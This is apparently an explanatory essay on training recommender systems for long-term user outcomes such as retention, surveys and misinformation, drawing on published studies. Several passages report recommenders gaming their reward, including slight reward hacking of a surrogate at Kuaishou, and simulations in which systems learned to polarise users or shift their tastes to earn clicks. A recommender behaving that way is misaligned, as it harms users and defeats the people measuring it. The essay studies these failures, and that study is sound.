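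A recommender trained on a surrogate is far more likely than a team of engineers to raise the surrogate score without improving retention. Engineers might propose a few changes a month, usually for reasons other than the score. Training searches through millions of possible adjustments for any that raise the score, whether or not they help retention. Kuaishou saw slight reward hacking of this kind. A surrogate that has predicted the results of past experiments well may therefore fail as a training target.

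### Where long-term targets have worked

Despite these problems, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used a surrogate index to help *The Boston Globe* decide which digital subscribers should get a discount to keep them from cancelling. In August 2018, the newspaper lowered the price for a random group from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The researchers used the next six months of payments and reading to forecast each subscriber's long-term revenue, and trained a policy on the forecasts.

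When the actual long-term revenue came in, Yang and colleagues trained a second policy on it. This policy performed about as well as the one trained on forecasts, and both forecasts and actual long-term revenue were better guides than short-term revenue. A second experiment, in July 2019, offered a wider range of discounts and gifts and kept some choices random so the policy could keep learning. The researchers estimate that the approach was worth $4–5 million over three years.

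This shows that a policy can learn from forecasts of a long-term outcome. But Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison of the two policies had low statistical power, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The task was also much easier than ranking a feed. The *Globe* chose among a handful of offers, made each choice once, and had six months of data before it needed to choose again. A discount is also a large intervention compared with one post among 2,100 in a month.

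Spotify has gone further and ranked podcasts on its home page by their estimated long-term value. The system in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) used Q-values, which are reinforcement learning estimates of future reward. In the eighth week of a live test, people with these recommendations spent 1.7% more time listening to podcasts. Early measurements can severely understate such gains, according to the paper. Podcasts are a favourable case because someone who likes a show can come back to it for months, which makes the benefit easier to trace than that of a single post. The listening-time result doesn't show whether people used Spotify more often or heard better podcasts.

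### Learning the weights from past experiments

Large platforms can also learn from the thousands of experiments they have already run. Suppose changes that raised saves by 1% tended to raise visits months later by 0.1%, while changes that raised clicks by 1% had no effect on later visits. The platform could then give saves a high weight and clicks a low one. Because it assigned people to groups at random, devoted users were about equally common in both groups of each experiment, so their loyalty shouldn't create a false link between saves and visits.

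Economists call experiments used in this way instruments. Sigerson and colleagues report that Meta used them in 2026 to build a model that predicts a new experiment's long-term results from its short-term ones. Meta researchers made the original conjecture, and this work, by Day and colleagues, is the closest thing to a follow-up from the company. But Sigerson and colleagues mention it in a single sentence and give no results. The model also predicts the effect of a whole experiment, and doesn't yet estimate how much each post contributed.

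Chance differences between groups can still bias this method. One group may happen to contain slightly more devoted people, who both save more and return more. Across many experiments with small true effects, these differences make it look as if saving causes people to return. One remedy is to split each experiment at random into two halves, and measure the change in saves in one half and the change in visits in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance differences are unrelated. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) presents corrections, developed for Netflix, that estimate this noise and adjust for it.

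The method also needs many long experiments, at least as many as there are measures in the index, according to the workshop paper. X's August 2026 code has about sixty predictions, so learning a separate weight for each would take at least sixty long experiments, and many more for reliable estimates. A relationship found in tests of notifications may not hold for ranking, so the experiments would also have to test changes to ranking, and few platforms have run that many of those.

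Still, this is probably the most realistic way to bring long-term outcomes into training. A platform could use it to decide how much a save, a long comment or a quick exit should count, then train a generative recommender on a reward with those weights. That would work against clickbait if the measures included some sign of disappointment. The result would be a value model with better-informed weights, but it would not trace each outcome back to each decision, which is what Meta's researchers described.

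### When the recommender learns from the test

All these methods assume the recommender stays the same while researchers measure its effects. A recent experiment suggests that this assumption can be a serious mistake.

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms used short videos recorded by 28 celebrities to remind viewers that it was late and encourage them to go to bed. For a week, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, stopping for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

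In the treatment group, use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% and overall use rose by 2.18%. After the campaign ended, overall use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for about six weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The reminders provided that information by accident. When people watched, the system updated its estimate of their tastes and changed what it showed them later, even after the boost had ended. Over the following eight weeks, the share of the treatment group's recommendations was 3.9% larger for games, 2.5% larger for anime and 2.4% smaller for books. In general, the categories that gained most were those often shown alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender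 doesn't choose, hardly changed.

The increase in use is well established because people were randomly assigned to the groups, but the explanation is less certain. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole increase, they raised night-time use by 93% among the people who saw one because of the campaign, which is a very large effect for a video of less than thirty seconds. The share of celebrity videos was only 0.6% higher in the later weeks, much less than the increase for games, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrities. People also became more likely to watch whatever the system recommended, and Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the videos worked as advertising and made people like the platform more.

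If long-term effects arise partly because a recommender retrains on users' behavior, a short test can be wrong even when it measures people's reactions perfectly. It records how users respond to a change, but not how recommendations will change once the system retrains on those responses. For example, a click on a teaser may disappoint the reader and also lead the system to show more teasers. A test that ends before the next update would miss the second effect, and so would a surrogate index based on that test, because the harm comes through later recommendations rather than the user's behavior in the first week.

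The control group can also change. Platforms usually train one model on everyone's data, so what the model learns from the treatment group affects the control group's feed. This makes the measured difference between the groups smaller than the full effect, so Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds. A platform could give each group its own model, trained only on that group's data. But Sigerson and colleagues caution that separating the data can make the test differ from what happens after launch, when the model learns from everyone.

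The same problem affects retentiveness, the change in later visits that one showing of an item causes. Its value depends on what the system shows next. A teaser may do little harm if good posts follow it, but more if the system responds with ten more teasers. Estimates made with one version of the recommender may therefore be wrong for the next. Pandora's effects took more than a year to settle, and a platform that waited that long would have retrained its recommender many times in the meantime.

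## Does a user's return show that the user was well served?

Even if a platform knew exactly how much each post changed a person's later visits, a recommender trained on those numbers would serve people well only if people come back to what is good for them. Shops can usually assume this about returning customers, but the assumption is less safe for social media, because many people seem to regret the time they spend there and still open the app the next day. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described a similar pattern in 2018. In a passage quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, he wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

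### Staying longer than intended

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models each person as two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a reflective self decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time the impulsive self will waste. The paper treats the reflective self's judgement as what the person really wants.

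During a visit, each item is worth v on average to the reflective self and costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item the person still wants more with probability q. Otherwise they have had enough, and further items are worth nothing to them. They can leave only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self, and each item grips it with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", the quality that makes someone reach for another potato chip. Then

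items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the person wanted, and the second covers the time they stayed on afterwards. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. With v at 1.3, W at 1 and q at 0.9, the formulas give:

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
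|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.8 | None, because the person quits | 0 |

If a platform raised p step by step, visits would get longer until the user suddenly stopped coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p changes, the setting with the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit.

Longer visits can also mean that users are better off. If the platform left p at 0 and raised q to 0.923, visits would again last 13 items, but the benefit would be 3.9 instead of 0. The platform couldn't tell these two cases apart from session length alone.

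Gripping content may also be worth more to the reflective self. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.3 + 0.4p. The benefit then peaks at 4 when p is 0.5 and visits last 11 items. Visits keep getting longer until p reaches 0.87, when they last about 16.5 items and the benefit is back to zero. A platform that optimizes for session length would therefore first help its users and then harm them, and it couldn't tell from session data when the change happened.

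Return visits are a better target in this model, because people quit when the app stops being worth their time. But one person's return shows only that the benefit isn't negative. The user in the table comes back as reliably for a benefit of 1 as for a benefit of 3. Retention is more informative across millions of people, because those with better things to do quit first, so a decline in quality would reduce the number of visitors. This supports the Meta group's idea, provided people open the app because they have decided it is worth their time.

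### Spreading useful posts thinly

Users can lose out even if they have perfect self-control. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) models a user who wants information to make a decision, dislikes waiting, and can leave at any time. The platform knows the user's preferences and chooses what to show to get as much attention as possible. The user would leave satisfied if shown the most useful item immediately, but would never start if nothing useful were ever shown, so the platform does best by offering enough useful information to attract the user without satisfying them right away.

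In their example, the user must choose between two options, each equally likely to be right. A correct choice is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and each unit of waiting time subtracts 2. The user can absorb only a limited amount of information at once, so the platform has to choose between frequent weak signals and rare strong ones.

| Signals | Chance of a correct choice | Average wait | Net value to the user |
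|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the user | 73% | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Stronger but rarer | 92% | 0.40 | 0.02 |

With the rarer signals, the user ends up better informed but waits more than three times as long, which cancels nearly all the benefit. Even rarer signals reduce the benefit to zero. Hébert and Zhong prove, in a much more general version of the model, that a platform that maximises attention makes its signals this rare. Its feed consists mostly of irrelevant posts, with an occasional very informative one.

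Holding back a useful post doesn't improve the score of a ranker that optimizes only for the next click, but it can improve the score of one that counts later attention. Optimizing for later attention can therefore make a feed worse for its users, even if the feed contains no clickbait or false content.

The result depends on the platform having near-total control over the signals it sends. If it can send only certain kinds, the user may keep some of the benefit. If the user's beliefs can change only gradually, the user keeps all of it under some conditions. In the model, the platform is also rewarded for attention rather than visits, and the user has only one decision to make. Someone with a new question every day could take the next one to a rival that answers faster, so a platform that trained its recommender on return visits would have less reason to ration useful posts than one that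 trained it on time spent.

### Habit and the cost of leaving alone

Opening an app is often less deliberate than Kleinberg and colleagues assume. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a randomised experiment that paid some people to use social media less for a limited period. These people kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. Other participants could limit their own future screen time, and they cut their use substantially. They would have had little reason to set limits if they had been content with how much they used their phones. The economists estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, although the figure depends on their model as well as on the experiment.

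People may also return because everyone else is there. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found that college students wanted, on average, $59 to deactivate TikTok and $47 to deactivate Instagram while other students stayed on. But they would have paid an average of $28 and $10, respectively, for everyone to deactivate, themselves included. Anyone using retention to measure satisfaction would wrongly count these students as satisfied.

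Despite both findings, retention can still be useful for comparing two feeds. In a randomised test, habit and social pressure start out about equally strong in both groups, so a difference in return visits may reflect what the feeds offer. The comparison becomes less reliable when the recommender can affect habit or social pressure. It could learn to raise return visits by favouring posts that people will be discussing the next day, or cliffhangers that get people into the habit of checking every morning.

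### Changing what users want

A recommender can also raise its score by changing people's tastes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting people better, or by changing its users or the mix of people who use it so that clicks are easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues built a small simulated news site. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top, the type of user who was shown it became more interested in its topic. Users who liked what they saw visited more often, and the others visited less. The recommender learned only to predict the next click. In half of the runs, the researchers trained 20 copies side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. The selected systems became accurate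 sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

Tastes were bound to shift in the simulation, so it can't show how often this happens in real life. Its results show that when systems are trained for immediate results, selecting among them by their later results can have some of the same effects as training a system for long-term results. Platforms do something similar when they keep the version of a ranker that does best in a long test.

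Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the feed would satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could earn more reward by serving them. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

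| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By original tastes | By tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but it did so by moving people towards items they would originally have valued at about zero. The short-sighted system also shifted people's tastes, but less.

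The last row shows a possible remedy. Carroll and colleagues added the second and third scores to the reward, so that the system lost points for changing people in ways that a random feed wouldn't. The penalised system did much better on both scores, but its engagement was 30% lower than the unpenalised system's. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but it would be large for a company that celebrates gains of 0.1%.

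A real platform can't observe users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of users from records of what they had seen and chosen. Penalised training with this model worked nearly as well. The model was too optimistic as a warning system, though. It gave an unpenalised recommender trained on simulated users a total score of 7.17, when the true total was 3.36, but it still ranked the recommenders in the right order.

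*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines the danger of "user tampering". A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different choice from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Drawing on research into polarisation, they assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more attached to their own. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. The chance of clicking on a left-wing post can rise to at most 75%.

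With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It first tried centrist and left-wing posts to find out the user's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on but which made the user more partisan, and it spent the second half showing left-wing posts. This could increase total clicks. For example, thirty left-wing posts with a 40% click rate would bring 12 clicks. If ten right-wing posts were enough to make the user as partisan as possible, those ten would bring 1 click and the remaining twenty posts, all left-wing, would bring 15, for a total of 16. With right-wing users the recommender did the reverse, and it showed centrist posts to centrists, whom it couldn't polarise.

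A much simpler method earned about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. Some of its success may have come from accidentally polarising people during the random phase. Even so, the learning system settled on the manipulative strategy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, so the availability of an equally good harmless strategy did not prevent manipulation.

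All three results come from simulations designed so that manipulation was possible and rewarded. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and add that nobody has measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that their simulation says little about how tampering would look on a real platform. There is also reason to doubt that current systems do much of it, since most assign credit only within a session or to a single video, which leaves little room to learn strategies that take weeks to work. Slow manipulation would also be hard to learn because the long-term signal is weak, which is the same reason a platform fails to learn that a teaser loses it a visit next month. But this protection would disappear as long-term credit assignment improved, so the concern grows with the success of Meta's idea.

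The remedies have drawbacks too. People's tastes change for good reasons, such as discovering jazz or hearing a convincing argument, and a system that penalises every change would keep showing them what they liked years ago. Krueger and colleagues tried moving recommenders between separate groups of users, so that no recommender could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in very simple tests but not on the simulated news site. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest that the part of the system that represents the user's interests should optimise only for the short term, and that only parts that represent others, such as creators, should optimise for the long term. This would rule out crediting recommendations for their long-term effects on users, which Meta's researchers hoped to do.

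### Using the timing of visits

Other researchers at Meta have tried to separate useful visits from impulsive ones. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) start from the two selves that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, but allow either to bring a person back. They assume that an impulse fades quickly, while the memory of a worthwhile visit lasts. If so, the timing of later visits should show whether a visit was useful or impulsive.

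Their model is a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. The rate at which a person opens the app at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′)) ]

where μ is the person's basic rate of visiting and the sum runs over earlier visits at times t′. For each earlier visit, α₁ is the expected number of further visits that it triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the number that it triggers because it was useful. Both depend on what the person saw. The impulsive effect fades at rate β₁ and the useful effect at the slower rate β₂.

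Suppose time is measured in days, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. A visit full of teasers has α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 0.1, while a visit full of good articles has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.5. Each triggers 0.6 further visits on average, so a system that only counted returns would rate them equally. But the teasers trigger about 0.05 visits after the first day, compared with about 0.19 for the good articles. The platform could use that difference to learn which content each person finds useful, and then rank by usefulness alone.

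Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the effects of usefulness and impulse on users' return can be told apart if they fade at different rates. In their simulations, ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible usefulness per visit. Ranking by a mixture of usefulness and impulse achieved about half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

The proof also assumes that what a person sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. Ordinary recommenders break this assumption because they use the person's history to choose posts. The method also needs a lot of data. One of the simulations used about a million visits by a single user, which would take 1,400 years at two visits a day. A platform could combine data from similar people, as the paper suggests, but it would then learn less about what each of them finds useful.

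Habit is a more basic problem, because the method can't separate impulsive effects from useful ones when both last equally long, and the paper's model excludes long-term addiction. The experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggests that habits can outlast whatever started them. If a habit brought someone back for weeks, the model would count those visits as signs of usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues caution against simply maximising daily active users, because a platform could do that by making each session so gripping that people keep returning on impulse.

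### Asking people what they thought

A platform can also use an item-level survey, in which it asks a small random sample of users about one post or video, such as whether it was worth their time. The platform trains a model to predict everyone else's answers and adds the prediction to the value model, as it would a predicted click. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used such surveys. YouTube asks people what they thought of a video, and Facebook has built models to predict whether people will find a post worth their time or inspirational. Other surveys cover the whole visit, such as one on YouTube's home page in 2023 in which users could complain of "too many 'clickbait' videos".

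Surveys have an advantage over clicks because the platform chooses whom to ask, so a few very active users don't dominate the results. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) analyses another problem that surveys help with. People know that platforms learn from what they do, and some change their behaviour to influence what they are shown. Someone might skip a post that interests them because they don't want more like it. In a related laboratory experiment, Cen and others found that more than half of users consciously adjusted their behaviour in this way. Clicks recorded under one algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to what people would do under another. If a platform uses a subtler signal, such as how long people pause on a post, users may learn to adjust that too.

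The predictions are weak, however. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explained about 4% of the variation. That is too little to predict whether a particular person will like a particular video, but it can still improve a feed. If answers and predictions follow a bell curve, the tenth of items with the highest predictions would score about 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some topics or users than for others.

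The wording of a survey also affects its results. On five-point scales, almost everyone answers 4 or 5, and posts meet the standard of "worth your time" so easily that the question barely separates good posts from excellent ones. This is why YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question that gets the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

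Recent tests suggest that training recommenders on survey answers can improve what people say about their feeds. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes EASQ, a system that trains a short-video ranker on questionnaire answers. In week-long tests on two feeds, more people said they were satisfied and fewer said they were dissatisfied, while watch time and time in the app also rose. The paper concludes that the system creates "sustained user value", but a week is too short to show that the value lasts.

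Two later systems build on EASQ. One, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), aims to correct bias in satisfaction data. It reports that retention, viewing and likes all rose in a seven-day test, and it counts all three as measures of satisfaction. But a biased system could also raise likes and viewing, so the gains don't show that the correction brought the ranking closer to what people would say if asked.

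*DrEM* (2026) addresses errors in the predictions that rankers combine, and its results show how loosely engagement and retention are linked. Adding the method to an earlier ranker raised likes by 0.625% and LT7, the seven-day retention measure, by 0.017%. Adding it to EASQ raised likes by only 0.048%, about one-thirteenth as much, but raised LT7 by 0.020%.

It is less clear whether surveys themselves improve retention. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but that some of their other surveys did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Research outside the companies hasn't settled the question either. The team behind POPROX, a news recommender built for academic experiments, regularly surveys its readers, partly to learn what people who seldom click think of their recommendations. In *What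 News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025), the team writes that it knows of almost no published work on how users' experience of a recommender changes over time.

Asking people about the platform as a whole gives a recommender little to train on, because their answers hardly change. In 2018, Facebook rebuilt its ranking around "meaningful social interactions", mainly with friends and family. This raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people after six months found no difference in general well-being. The effect of a single post would be far too small for such surveys to detect.

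Survey questions about single posts and direct complaints can show that a reader felt cheated by a headline, which a return visit can't. In 2022, Facebook tested a model that predicted dislikes from small signs such as closing a post. Using it in ranking raised the "worth your time" measure by 3.3% and cut inflammatory viral posts by 8% to 10%. An earlier test that ranked political posts by predicted survey responses also reduced views of misinformation. Surveys and complaints depend on the reader noticing a problem, so they help less against false stories that readers believe.

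## Would long-term credit reduce false content that users do not notice?

People who fall for clickbait usually realize it within seconds, and their disappointment can show up later as a quick exit, a complaint or a missed visit. But a user who believes a false story may never learn that it was false, and may even have enjoyed it. The harm may also fall on other people. If a parent believes a false claim about a vaccine and doesn't vaccinate their child, a classmate may catch measles, and the parent's later use of the app will not show it.

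In the earlier example of an app that shows one item a day, a longer horizon favours a false item with a click rate of 0.30 and a return rate of 0.95. The false item ties with clickbait at 0.30 clicks when γ = 0, but when γ = 1 it is worth 6.0 clicks, which is twice as much as clickbait and more than the solid item's 4.0. A recommender with perfect long-term credit could therefore remove clickbait and replace some of it with convincing falsehoods.

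This example assumes that people who read false stories come back as readily as people who read true ones. If falsehood drove readers away, long-term credit would work against it too.

### Do people turn away from falsehood?

People notice some false content when they are asked to judge it. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar (2026) had 203 adults rate mock social media posts that were true or false and written in a clickbait or plain style. On average, participants found the false posts less truthful and less credible, and were less inclined to like or comment on them. But they were no less inclined to share them, and sharing brings posts to new readers.

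The clickbait style lowered trust in accurate posts more than in false ones. Participants more susceptible to misinformation were also more likely to believe the false posts, so the signal was weakest among the people most at risk. The responses were also stated intentions from people who had been asked to think about truthfulness, and someone scrolling through a feed is probably less alert.

Repetition may make falsehood harder to notice. *You won't believe it!*, a psychological study, found that people judge clickbait headlines to be truer if they have seen them before, although the effect is smaller than for ordinary statements. By contrast, readers can learn from being repeatedly disappointed by clickbait.

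People on Twitter rarely unfollow accounts that spread false claims. In *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024) identified accounts ("spreaders") that had shared health stories rated false or mostly false by PolitiFact's fact-checkers. They then compared whom about 2,500 of the spreaders' followers were following in March and October 2023. The followers had cut 266 of their 8,052 ties to spreaders (3.3%, or 0.52% a month), compared with 4.33% of their ties to other accounts.

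This doesn't prove that people like false claims, because many may have kept following a spreader who was a friend. In a larger sample, 69% of the ties to spreaders were mutual, and people were less than half as likely to cut a mutual tie as a one-sided one. Ashkinaze and colleagues adjusted their comparison for how large and active the accounts were, but not for whether the ties were mutual. People were also more likely to unfollow spreaders who posted often, which suggests that some were tired of the volume rather than the falsehood. Either way, unfollows would give a recommender that tracked each pair of viewer and author, as Kuaishou's does, little evidence that the content was false.

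*The Spread of (Mis)information* (Rezaee, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment that measured use of a whole platform. It took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic on Baang, a service in Pakistan that people phone to record and listen to posts. In the control group, moderators dealt with false claims about the virus after they had appeared. For the other users, moderators checked every post before it appeared, and either blocked false ones or attached a rebuttal. These versions had 18% fewer daily users and 41% fewer total minutes of use than the control version.

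Most of that loss probably wasn't caused by the absence of the false posts. The average false post got only 11 plays in the control group, hundreds fewer than the average official post. Checking also delayed every post. Among people who posted, use fell mainly after their first post, once they had experienced the delay.

A more informative comparison is between false posts and similar posts without false claims. In the control group, people used Baang more after hearing a false post. When a rebuttal came with the false post, the difference disappeared. This suggests that a correction can remove the extra use that follows a false post, although Rezaee and colleagues did not find that it reduced use below the level that followed an ordinary post.

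Facebook has come closer to testing the outcome that a long-term recommender would probably use. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that the company trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world", then demoted those posts. People saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker demotion on more posts. This left more of the objectionable posts in the feed but didn't reduce visits, and Facebook adopted it.

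A recommender trained on visits would have scored the first version below no demotion at all. But "bad for the world" covers more than false claims, and Roose and colleagues don't give the size of the drop in visits or the length of the test. YouTube's early loss from demoting tabloid videos reversed within three months, and the drop in visits might have reversed too.

Some evidence points the other way. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Social Media and Misinformation*, an opinion article, describes a laboratory game about voting in which players could share information on a platform. When the rules allowed false posts, players made fewer connections and posted less. But the game ended with a cash payment, so players had a reason to care whether the information was accurate. People reading about a distant scandal usually have no money at stake.

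In a 2020 experiment on Facebook, researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by a third for more than 23,000 people. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, these people then saw less from known sources of misinformation, and the time they spent on Facebook didn't change. Misinformation was only a small part of what the researchers removed, so this is weak evidence about how false content affects use. The experiment doesn't show that cutting false content drives people away or brings them back.

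### Removing untrustworthy sources for three months

If false posts changed what people believed, they might eventually change how people used the platform. A study led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin, published in *Science Advances* in July 2026, tested whether such posts change beliefs. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers on Facebook and Instagram. A source counted as untrustworthy if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it posting falsehoods at least twice.

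The removal cut exposure in the targeted feeds by about 70%. AdNews' *Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026) reports that Facebook users in the treatment group saw an average of 2.6 posts a day from these sources instead of 5.6, and Instagram users saw 10.6 instead of 22.9. Both averages fell by about 54%, presumably less than 70% because people still came across the sources elsewhere in the apps.

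None of the ten main outcomes changed measurably on either platform. They included belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarisation and trust in the media. They concern beliefs and attitudes, so they don't show whether people visited more or less often.

Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, describes the limits of the result in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The treatment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Meta was also running 63 emergency measures around the election, which by one estimate had already cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. The experiment also counted a source as trustworthy unless fact-checkers had flagged it.

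The experiment could also miss small shifts in opinion. If all 8,000 people in each group had answered a yes-or-no question about a false claim, and opinion had been evenly split, the test would reliably detect only a shift of at least 2.2 percentage points, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes used earlier. A one-point shift would probably go undetected, yet across the 231 million adult US Facebook accounts that the team studied, it would amount to 2.3 million people.

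Observational evidence is consistent with the experiment. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined two large panel surveys, one on the 2020 election and one on COVID-19, with records of participants' online activity. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. But someone can use Facebook for hours without seeing a false story, so a weak link with overall use could hide a stronger link with exposure to false content.

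Other results suggest that it matters which posts are hidden. In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used an app to hide leading politicians' posts from people's timelines on X. This made participants less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share content from unreliable sources. A system that penalises only websites and pages with repeated fact-checking strikes could miss many politicians' posts.

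Averages are also a poor guide to the people who see the most false content. On Facebook, 23% of accounts received nearly 80% of all the content that came from untrustworthy sources. For the top 2.5%, or nearly six million accounts, at least 14% of everything they saw came from such sources. The experiment found no effect among heavy consumers either, but its estimates for them were less precise. In a review of behavioural research on misinformation, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues describe exposure as concentrated in a narrow fringe with strong motivations to seek it out. If these people come back for such content, long-term credit would lead the system to show them more of it.

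These findings weaken the claim that false posts quickly mislead the average user. They do not rule out slow effects over years, effects on small groups, or harm to people who never saw the posts. The smaller the effect on readers themselves, the less a recommender can learn from their later behaviour about which posts are false.

### Where else could the signal come from?

A platform that wants less false content needs information beyond readers' clicks and visits. One source is a rating of the publisher, such as Facebook's secret score for "news ecosystem quality", which normally played a minor part in ranking. Roose and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give it more weight a few days after the 2020 election. Posts from CNN, NPR and *The New York Times* became more visible, and posts from highly partisan pages on both left and right became less so. The change did not depend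 on readers noticing falsehoods, but Facebook treated it as temporary.

Showing ratings to readers seems to achieve less than using them in the ranking formula, which at least changes what people see, whether or not they pay attention to the ratings. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* reports a test of labels from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. On average, the labels did little to improve the quality of the news people read, and they didn't reduce false beliefs.

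Fact-checks judge individual claims, so they can catch a false story from a normally reliable publisher, but they are slow to produce. Meta's partners published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. Software matched the partners' verdicts to other posts and labelled about 180 million pieces of content over the year. But UTS cites an estimate that, for COVID-19 vaccines, misleading content without a flag had 46 times the total impact of everything fact-checkers had flagged. If that is right, removing every flagged item would have reduced the combined impact by only about 2%.

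Surveys can help reduce misinformation even when their questions aren't about truth. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to its "worth your time" question when ranking political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The test was too short to show whether the reduction would last.

Some readers evidently recognise false or worthless political posts, and a model can apply their survey answers to posts that other people would see. But if the model predicts each user's own answer, it may correctly predict that a committed believer will rate a false story well worth their time. To protect that reader, the platform would have to use ratings of the post from a broad sample of people. The survey would then serve as a signal of the post's quality rather than a prediction of each user's satisfaction.

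Another option is to add a "Trust" button, which Ceylan and Wood (2026) propose in *From Likes to Trusts*. In experiments, people gave more Trusts to accurate posts than inaccurate ones, and people who received this feedback began to share more accurate content, even when it was less interesting. On a real platform, though, groups might press the button for whatever supports their side. Cunningham and colleagues report that people already use controls such as reporting and blocking to influence what others see.

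### A price on false content, or a limit

Once a platform has an estimate of how likely each post is to be false, it can use that estimate in two main ways. It can charge a price for each expected view of false content:

maximise Σ uₜ − λ · Σ fₜ

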